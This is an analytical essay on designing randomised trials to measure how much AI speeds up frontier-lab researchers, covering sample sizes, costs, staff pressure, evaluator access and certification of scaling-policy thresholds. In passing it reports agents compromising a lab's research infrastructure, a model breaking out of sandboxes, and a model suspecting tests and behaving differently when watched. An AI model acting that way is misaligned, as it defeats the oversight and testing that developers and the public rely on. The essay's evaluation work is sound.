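The institute should measure how much of their own time researchers spend on each task, not the hours between starting and finishing it. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, so tasks often overlap. METR had screen recordings, but labelling them by hand is slow, and it labelled 143 hours, 29% of the time its developers worked. Chan and colleagues suggest time-tracking software, which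 would take less work, though they list privacy among the problems to solve.

Measuring only speed would reward sloppy work, so people who don't know which arm produced the results should score them. A script could remove names and timestamps, run all code through the same formatter and put all write-ups into one template. Two scorers would grade each result and guess which arm it came from. If they guess right about half the time, the blinding has worked. With 200 results, they would rarely exceed 57% by chance. They may well do better than that, since AI tends to write longer code and nobody can shorten it without changing the work under review. The shadow evaluations weren't blinded. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the team accepts that the reviewers might also have preferred their own approach.

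Before the first draw, the institute should write down the regression it will run, its rules for excluding tasks, its stopping date, and the figures it will publish regardless of the result. Choosing the analysis afterwards could change the result substantially, since METR's alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Academics put such plans on public registers, but a lab might object that the plan reveals what its researchers are working on. The institute could instead publish a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. When the institute later releases the plan, readers can check it against the hash.

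The code, recordings and task descriptions would stay on the lab's machines. The institute would hold the random assignments, times, scores and the key linking them to people, so that the lab couldn't look up how an individual employee did. It would publish the speedup factor and its uncertainty interval, how many people refused to take part, how many tasks were abandoned, every departure from the plan, and a general description of the tasks.

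### How many tasks the trial needs

The number of tasks depends on the size of the effect and on how much task times vary. Let d be the natural logarithm of the speedup factor, s the standard deviation of log task times, and n the number of tasks in each arm. The average of one arm has variance s²/n, so the difference between two arms has a standard error of s√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

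n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With s = 1, detecting a speedup of 1.25x takes about 315 tasks per arm, and detecting 2x takes about 33. Distinguishing 2x from 1.5x takes about 190, because d is then the log of 2/1.5. A trial therefore needs far fewer tasks to detect a large speedup than to measure its size.

METR's data suggest that s is below 1. The first trial's interval, from 2% to 39% more time, implies a standard error of 0.079 on the log scale. It had 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, so s is 0.079 / √(1/136 + 1/110), or about 0.62. Pooling the two groups in the second trial gives a standard error of 0.058, and with 800 tasks split evenly between the arms, s is about 0.82. The second value is safer for planning because it comes from the period when developers had begun using agents, although it may already include some of the variation between people.

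These values also depend on the developers' forecasts, which the regression uses to account for differences in task length. A researcher who hasn't worked by hand for a year may forecast badly, which would raise s.

The formula treats every task as independent, but one person will do many of them, and AI may help some people much more than others. Suppose AI's effect varies between people with a standard deviation of τ on the log scale, and each person does m tasks, half in each arm. One person's results then estimate the average effect with variance τ² + 4s²/m instead of 4s²/m, so the number of tasks has to grow by this factor:

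1 + m × τ² / (4s²)

With 15 tasks each, about as many as in METR's first trial, and an assumed τ of 0.2, the factor is 1.22. If the institute randomises by person instead, the factor is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between people. With ρ = 0.2, that is 3.8.

| Tasks needed per arm | To detect 1.25x | To detect 2x | To tell 2x from 1.5x |
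| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 1 | 315 | 33 | 190 |
| s = 0.62, from METR's first trial | 121 | 13 | 73 |
| s = 0.82, from METR's second trial | 212 | 22 | 128 |
| s = 0.82, randomising by task, 15 tasks per person | 259 | 27 | 156 |
| s = 0.82, randomising by person, 15 tasks per person | 805 | 84 | 485 |

If the trial randomised by task, it would need about 35 people to detect a 1.25x speedup and 21 to tell 2x from 1.5x. Detecting a 2x speedup would take 27 tasks per arm, which would need only four people, but that is too few to generalise to a lab.

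The result is sensitive to τ. At τ = 0.5, someone one standard deviation above the average would gain 1.65 times as much from AI as the average person, which seems possible in a lab where some staff run sixteen agents and others run one. Distinguishing a 2x speedup from a 1.5x speedup would then take about 305 tasks per arm. Asking each person to do more tasks would barely help, because most of the uncertainty would come from which people joined the trial. The stricter false-alarm rate of 1 in 200 in *Principles and Guidelines* would raise any figure in the table by about 70%.

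These numbers are a reason to give the no-AI arm the smaller share of the tasks. Staff dislike that arm most, and it needs the fewest tasks if AI's total effect is several-fold. Most of the tasks would go to the comparison with last year's model, where the difference is probably smaller and staff are less likely to refuse.

### What slow work costs the lab

A control arm uses up time that AI would have saved the lab's researchers. If a task takes two hours with AI, and AI makes people k times as fast, doing it without AI takes an extra 2 × (k − 1) hours. The 156 control tasks that distinguish a 2x speedup from 1.5x would also distinguish 12x from 9x, because only the ratio matters. If the true speedup is 2x, those tasks take 312 extra hours, about two working days for each of 21 participants. If it is the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, they take 3,432 extra hours, or about four weeks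 each. A precise answer therefore takes more staff time when the speedup is larger, which is also when a government would be most worried.

The institute could stop any no-AI task that is unfinished after eight hours and record only that it would have taken longer. For tasks that take two hours with AI, the trial could then show that AI makes people at least four times as fast, but not whether the factor is 5x or 12x. That might be enough for many purposes.

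A participant's lost hours don't include delays to other people. If a participant is slow to fix a fault in a training run, a whole team may wait. Managers could exempt urgent tasks before random assignment, but AI may help most, or least, with urgent work, so every exemption brings back some of the selection bias that randomization removes. Capping the number of exemptions per team and publishing how many were used would at least limit how many tasks the trial leaves out and show readers the total.

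### Staff who can't easily say no

Researchers whose director has welcomed the trial may worry that refusing to take part, or having a slow week without AI, will count against them at their next pay review. The usual protections are an invitation from the institute, a promise not to tell the lab who declined, and an outside ethics board. But in a group of 21, colleagues will notice who has stopped using agents, and the lab can see it in its usage logs. Randomising by task helps a little, because everyone in the trial works both with and without AI.

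Recent firings at OpenAI may make lab staff more cautious about dealing with outsiders. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators. The firings may have had nothing to do with that role. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering findings. Staff who take part in a trial would need similar protection, which the institute can't enforce without some legal power over the employer.

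Participants will also have some idea whether their employer wants a high figure for investors or a low one for regulators. If, without quite meaning to, they work 10% more slowly than they could on the control tasks, a true speedup of 2x would be measured as 2.2x. On the log scale that error is about 0.10, roughly the same as the standard error of a trial large enough to tell 2x from 1.5x, and recruiting more people wouldn't reduce this bias.

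Hiding which model each participant has would help, as long as experienced users can't recognise it. Before the draw, the institute could also ask participants in private what result they expect and what they think the company would like, then check whether the measured effect matches their answers. With 21 people it could detect only a strong pattern. It is somewhat reassuring that the developers in METR's first trial expected a speedup but recorded times that showed a slowdown, though they had no employer with a stake in the result.

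### Models that change during the trial

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, and its researchers had newer internal versions in between. A trial that ran through the autumn would have averaged the effects of several tools. Fixing the versions for the length of the trial would avoid this, but the longer the trial lasted, the further the AI arm's tools would fall behind those used by the rest of the lab. Participants may object to that almost as much as to having no AI.

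Keeping the trial short is a better remedy. If AI truly doubles speed, 15 tasks that each take two hours with AI, half of them done by hand at four hours each, come to about 45 hours of work per person, so the trial could fit into two or three weeks between model releases. If it has to run longer, the institute can divide it into fortnights, randomize separately in each, and compare the arms only within each fortnight. A new model then changes the size of the effect from one fortnight to the next but doesn't bias the comparison.

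Some changes at the lab would stop the trial. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with many more restrictions. When the company tightened the rules for Astra in August, the computing power it assigned to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and researchers moved much of it to other models. Any task in progress would have taken longer for reasons unrelated to the random assignment. No institute could reasonably ask a lab to delay safety measures for a trial, so the registered plan would have to state when a disruption would end the trial.

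### Keeping secrets and publishing a number

A list of what a lab's researchers plan to do for the next fortnight is close to a list of its trade secrets, and labs have worried about disclosing much less. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaks. Even the METR team that Anthropic admitted in October can't normally see the architecture of the company's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic is worried because evaluators may also work for other companies. An institute that tests every lab's models would raise the same concern.

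In the illustration, the institute's analysts read the tasks on the lab's machines and take away only a table of draws, times and scores. This protects the research. The speedup factor itself is much less sensitive than the work behind it. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of such trials as low to moderate, mainly because the results could undermine a company's marketing or alarm the public.

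Outsiders then have to take the institute's word that the tasks were typical. METR's assessment of Anthropic had this problem. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some sceptics found the study short on empirical rigour, and attributes this largely to Anthropic's redactions. A trial could publish more than METR did, including how long each task took but not what it was, because the times alone reveal little. An institute could also ask a second agency to check the tasks. Neither step would satisfy a critic who suspects that the lab steered easy work into the sample.

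### Who gets through the door

Labs have so far let outsiders in voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. The four agreed to the same exercise in the same month, which suggests that a government could get several labs to take part at once. Taking part together might also make each lab less afraid of being the only one to slow down. But the pilot did not require any of them to change how its staff worked.

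Since September 2026, the companies have promised more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for labs to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The two have since carried this out quite differently:

| | Anthropic, from 15 October | OpenAI, from 16 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
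| Who | Six METR staff, with SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have; no customer data, privileged legal papers or model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and some staff; no internal Slack |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
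| Publication | METR needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic groups its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. The highest tier, which only METR had reached in October, adds employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

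Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that their access falls well short. He also thinks Goodfire's part, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contract work.

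For a trial, the terms covering what staff say and do matter more than the office space. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Almost everything a trial measures is employee behaviour, so on the same terms a lab could refuse to attest to a result it disliked, and the institute could report only that it had a result. The agreement would need to settle the publication terms before randomisation begins, while neither side knows the result.

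An embedded evaluator also only observes. The METR team can read documents and question researchers, but running a trial means telling those researchers which tools to use on a given morning, which requires their managers' cooperation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the scopes for OpenAI's four assessors, and none includes research speed. METR did study research speed at Anthropic in its assessment from August to October, but it used records and interviews.

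None of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is a government body. Anthropic defends its approach by comparing it to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, the two companies choose who examines them. A government institute with a right to enter the labs would be closer to bank supervision.

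### Who is asking for measurement, and of what kind

The people calling for better evidence mostly want labs to hand over figures they already have or could easily collect. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. The Institute for Progress supports some government preparation for pacing automated research, and its president, Timothy Fist, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity.

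OpenAI argued in its September report that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and it repeated the idea in its November report. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants regulators to make labs publish this progress, and wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety commitments.

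A reporting duty would cost little and cover every lab. Without common definitions, though, each lab would choose its own measures, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. There are also doubts about how far OpenAI would cooperate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, on technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was that OpenAI had tried to weaken or block state proposals, including one in Massachusetts, that would make outside audits compulsory. OpenAI could support reporting indicators and oppose audits without contradicting itself, but a trial is much more like an audit.

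Chan and colleagues come closest to requesting randomised trials. Their 14 metrics include "AI R&D Performance RCTs", which compare people working with AI, people working without it, and AI working alone on research tasks. They suggest using these trials to find out whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, which matters because safeguards could fall behind if it doesn't. In the protocol above, this would mean enrolling enough safety researchers to analyse them separately, and roughly doubling the sample to get a precise estimate for each group.

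They recommend the trials to companies, however, and warn that trials take significantly more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys. Skilled machine learning staff are expensive to recruit, and trials are hard to compare because their participants differ. For governments they propose confidential reporting, perhaps published only as industry averages, and suggest starting with four measures: how labs divide their computing power, how much of their research budget goes on computing rather than people, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. A ministry could collect all four without timing anyone's work. The first two show how much work a lab is handing to machines, but a lab could double its spending on agents and get very little extra research from them. Detecting that requires some estimate of what its staff would have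 done otherwise.

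## Whether a trial result could certify that a threshold has been crossed

A body with recognised authority certifies a threshold by formally finding that a lab has or has not crossed it. A government institute could base that finding on a trial only if the trial measured what the threshold limits. These trials measure how much AI speeds up researchers, but most of the labs' thresholds for automated AI research limit something else, usually how fast models improve or what AI can do without people.

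### What the thresholds limit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also counts the threshold as met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

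- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- The pace is double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
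- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9x. A year at double the rate would bring 81x. If compute still grew only 3x, algorithms would have to improve 27x in that year, which is why Cotra thinks doubled progress takes a labour speedup of at least 4x. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the company had already applied this distinction to that model, reasoning that a productivity gain of about 4x did not amount to doubled progress.

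An uplift trial therefore measures one cause of the pace in Anthropic's definition. A trial is much better at testing the causal condition, but Anthropic makes that condition easy to meet, because AI's role only has to be plausible. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and half that share would still be enough. The argument in November was mostly about whether the pace had doubled, which a trial can address only indirectly.

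OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds. The wording in this table follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and either framework may have changed since.

| Threshold | What it requires | Would an uplift trial measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | No, because AI has to work without people |
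| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Only one cause of it |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, relative to 2024 | Yes, with the right control arm |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No |
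| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Only one cause of it, and there is no number to compare it with |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost | No, because AI has to work without people |

OpenAI's High threshold suits a trial best. Researchers would do some tasks with a 2024 model and a hired engineer, and others with the newest model alone, and the institute would compare the times. The engineers would need time to learn the codebase, so a few weeks of their help may be worth less than a permanent assistant's. In OpenAI's poll, nearly all the researchers already preferred the newest model to a 2024 model and an engineer, but a poll can't show that they are right.

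### How Anthropic ruled on its own threshold

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic made five statements about its threshold in documents written for different readers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
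| August | Risk report, covering models up to 15 July | Threshold not met |
| 26 October | Prospectus | The company might not identify an acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met it |

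SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was already less sure in the August report than before. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025. METR reviewed the private version and estimated the acceleration at just under 2x. It thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

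The statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. The system card is about one model. In the second amendment, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic wrote that it had made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress. That wording is sensible because a benchmark trend turns upward only after the lab has trained better models, so a company that waited for the trend would act months after the research had sped up.

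Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions.

thezvi thinks Mythos 5.2 itself should have counted as meeting the threshold. Anthropic estimated in the system card that its progress had accelerated by 1.88x, with a 95% interval of 1.62x to 2.28x, and 32 of 100 recalculations of the trend gave 2x or more. He argues that a company with those figures can't confidently deny a doubling. That is correct, but the same figures don't confirm a doubling either. Cotra had concluded a few days earlier, from METR's assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's 1.9x was also a little under the line, so she too was relying on a judgement about what to do with an uncertain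 number.

Anthropic alone made the decision. Under its policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final judgement about a risk assessment, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that will elect most of the board after the share sale. The Trust may request an outside review. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, though METR reviewed the section on automated research. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold and important information has been redacted from the public version. It is unclear whether this requirement already applies, because Anthropic based its November determination on models it expected to build.

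Anthropic published the determination in a filing that also set the price range for its shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the sale at up to $64.4 billion. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, so Anthropic may have disclosed the finding there because of securities law, whatever its safety policy required.

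### What a certificate needs

A certificate needs a measurable quantity, a cut-off, a decision rule that turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or no, tolerated error rates, and an expiry date. Anthropic's policy is specific about the cut-off but leaves most of the rest to judgement.

The policy defines the threshold in terms of "aggregate capabilities" but doesn't specify an index for measuring them. Anthropic and METR both used AECI. The choice of analysis changed METR's estimate so much that an institute would have to commit to the benchmarks, models and statistical method before seeing the data.

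Even a simple threshold like 2x needs a baseline. According to Infobae, METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy also requires double the pace of the fastest earlier stretch. If the fastest three generations in that period improved 10% faster than the average, METR's 1.9x would be only 1.73x by the policy's definition. The definition also keeps changing. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A company can have good reasons to improve a definition, but a certificate means little if the company can redefine the threshold during the institute's trial.

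Anthropic admits that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether it has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He expects labs to change or ignore a threshold that they cross without apparent harm, but to act on an obvious danger even if it crosses no threshold.

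A trial could produce a false alarm, certifying a crossing that hasn't happened, or a miss, failing to certify one that has. How many of each a government should tolerate depends on what the certificate triggers. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold commits the company mainly to stronger security research, comprehensive logging of critical AI development work, and tests of how well its models are aligned. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. A false alarm would burden Anthropic fairly little. If a law required every lab to stop training at the threshold, a false alarm could cost the industry billions of dollars, and a miss could let a dangerous acceleration continue without safeguards.

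### Judging 1.9x against a cut-off of 2x

METR's estimate of 1.9x, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, neither confirms nor excludes a doubling. Whether it counts as a crossing depends on who has the burden of proof:

| Rule for declaring a crossing | Verdict on METR's estimate | If the true pace is 1.5x | If it is 2x | If it is 2.5x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole interval is above 2x | Not crossed | under 1% | 2.5% | 29% |
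| The best estimate is at least 2x | Not crossed | 4% | 50% | 92% |
| Any part of the interval reaches 2x | Crossed | 56% | 97.5% | over 99% |

The last three columns give the chance that each rule would declare a crossing. The calculation uses a standard error of 0.16 on the log scale, roughly what the width of METR's interval implies, and includes only sampling error. The real uncertainty is larger, since METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3x to 3x.

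If the institute has to prove that a lab has crossed the 2x threshold, it will miss most labs whose progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, and it would have an 80% chance of proving a crossing only at a true pace of about 3.1x. If the lab has to prove that it hasn't crossed, more than half of labs at 1.5x would fail, and a lab would need a true pace of about 1.3x or less to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Using the best estimate would be a compromise between these two rules, but a lab at exactly 2x would have about an even chance of being judged to have crossed.

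Anthropic's interval of 1.62x to 2.28x is narrower than METR's, yet all three rules give the same verdicts on it. Greater precision helps only if the true pace is some distance from the cut-off. The institute would need a standard error of about 0.034, roughly a fifth of METR's, to have an 80% chance of proving that a pace of 2.2x exceeds 2x. Benchmark trends don't have that much data, because a lab trains only a few frontier models a year.

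Adding people and tasks makes a trial more precise, but certifying that a threshold has been crossed also requires converting the measured speedup into an overall pace of progress. Suppose a trial measured a labour speedup of exactly 7x. If labour has a weight of 0.35 in algorithmic progress and algorithms supply half of overall growth, the overall pace is 1.5x. With a labour weight of 0.55 and algorithms supplying two thirds of growth, it is 2.3x. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and they put the lab on opposite sides of the threshold. Only better evidence about how labour and compute combine would narrow that range, not a larger trial, and such evidence would also improve every later certification.

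### Arguments for certifying by trial

The most obvious argument for having a government trial certify that a threshold has been crossed is independence. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the measure, held the data and announced the result, while it was preparing to sell shares. It writes in its own policy that having third parties judge whether each developer's safety case is adequate is probably the best way to implement its recommendations for the whole industry. For now, Anthropic chooses its external reviewers with the Trust's approval, asks for their comments within 30 days, and doesn't have to follow them.

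Governments already have some access to models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before it came out, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such tests show an institute what the model can do, but not how much it speeds up Anthropic's staff.

A trial also gives a causal estimate, which is especially useful for claims like Anthropic's in the system card, that using the model internally does not double the company's rate of progress. Random assignment can isolate one model's effect, at least the part that comes from people working faster, while a benchmark trend across many models can't. If a trial compared the new model with the previous one and found a 1.1x gain in labour, it would be very unlikely that the new model alone had doubled the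 rate of progress.

An institute can also fix the rules for a trial before anyone knows the result. In the autumn, Anthropic's statements changed three times in 15 days while the estimates moved closer to the threshold, and critics suspected the company of adjusting its reasoning to suit its releases. An institute that had committed in August to a cut-off, an analysis plan and a decision rule would have been much harder to accuse of this. It would also have been less able to respond sensibly to evidence it had not anticipated.

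A further weakness of testing models alone is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Uplift trials partly avoid this problem because the model does ordinary work for ordinary staff and may have little reason to behave differently. However, the staff know they are in a trial, so they may change their own behaviour.

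### Why a trial would probably not be enough

The main objection is the gap between task speed and the pace of progress, because adding participants can't close it. An institute could avoid the conversion by asking a legislature to set the threshold as a labour speedup. But to limit a dangerous pace, the legislature would have to choose the corresponding speedup, and would face the same uncertainty. That speedup would also rise over time. Cotra expects that, as easy ideas run out, sustaining doubled progress will need a labour speedup of about 10x, so a limit chosen for the start of an acceleration would soon be too low.

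When researchers refuse to include the tasks where AI helps them most, the trial's estimate is too low. This bias would matter more in a certificate than in a research paper. If it were the only bias, an estimate above the threshold would still prove a crossing, because the true value would be even higher. But the trial could never prove that the threshold hadn't been crossed, which is what a lab seeking clearance would want. In practice, other errors raise the estimate, so the institute couldn't safely treat its figure as a minimum either.

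A certification may also be out of date before it is useful. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5x or more in late September, thezvi notes, and METR's estimate six weeks later was about 1.9x. Some of that rise came from new data on models that already existed, so the pace may have changed less. The staff's own estimates of their uplift doubled in a few months. If a trial finds a labour speedup of 3x, and the true figure doubles every four months, it will pass 4x after about seven weeks. RAND published its cyber trial about four months after the last participant finished.

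Evidence that a lab is below a threshold should therefore expire quickly, perhaps when staff start using a substantially better model. Evidence that a lab is above it could stay valid longer, since researchers rarely become slower unless they lose their tools. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may be up to 30 days out of date when published. That is slow for a threshold that a lab might cross between two reports.

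The lab would also have the most influence over a trial when the result is close to the threshold. It supplies the people, the tasks and the model, and it may have more than one version of the model to offer. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. thezvi thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model to keep it below 2x. He offers no direct evidence, and developers change models before release for many other reasons, including safety. Either way, an institute would have to specify which version it was certifying. It should probably choose the one researchers use internally, because that is the one speeding up their work.

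Together, these objections make it unlikely that a trial alone could support a formal finding about the pace of AI progress, especially one with legal consequences, though a trial result could still be useful. OpenAI's High threshold is the main exception, because it refers to help given to individual researchers, which a trial can measure.

### Narrower uses

A trial could be one input to a judgement that also uses benchmark trends and records of computing power. Taking METR's interval at face value, the chance that Anthropic's pace had reached 2x was a little under 40%. A trial result three times as likely if the pace had doubled as if it hadn't would raise that chance to about 64%. That might justify an inspection or a temporary increase in security, but a government would want much more confidence before certifying a crossing. The threefold figure would depend on assumptions about labour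 and compute, so the institute should publish the figure and let others substitute their own.

A trial may be more useful for early warning than for certification. In the November filing, Anthropic warned that much of the evidence about its pace comes from lagging indicators. A trial measures how fast people work today, before the models they are working on exist, so it could detect an acceleration months earlier than benchmarks do. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. One candidate is a 4x labour speedup on a fixed mix of research tasks, the smallest that would double the overall pace under Cotra's assumptions. A trial could test for that even if the institute cut off the longest control tasks. If the warning triggered only extra reporting and a closer look by outsiders, a few false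 alarms would do little harm.

A trial could still miss a threshold that has been crossed. If labour speedups convert into overall progress at the more generous end of the range, a speedup a little below 4x could be enough to double progress. Agents that do whole projects alone would also speed up a lab without speeding up anyone in the trial. Chan and colleagues' proposed arm, in which AI works without people, would partly address this second problem.

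Trials could also check the figures that companies already produce, such as the staff surveys whose calibration METR (2026) questioned. An institute could poll participants just before a trial, using the company's own questions, and compare their answers with the measured speedup. If they reported 12x and the trial measured 4x, readers would have reason to discount the company's other polls, although the size of the error may vary between groups and change with each new model.

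Work records need the same kind of check. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa is a METR researcher and says that some of his colleagues disagree with him. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI makes code 47% longer for the same work, as it may have done in METR's first trial, eight times as many lines would represent about 5.4 times as much work. An institute could measure code length in both arms of a lab trial with almost no extra effort, which would help outsiders interpret the lab's later code counts.
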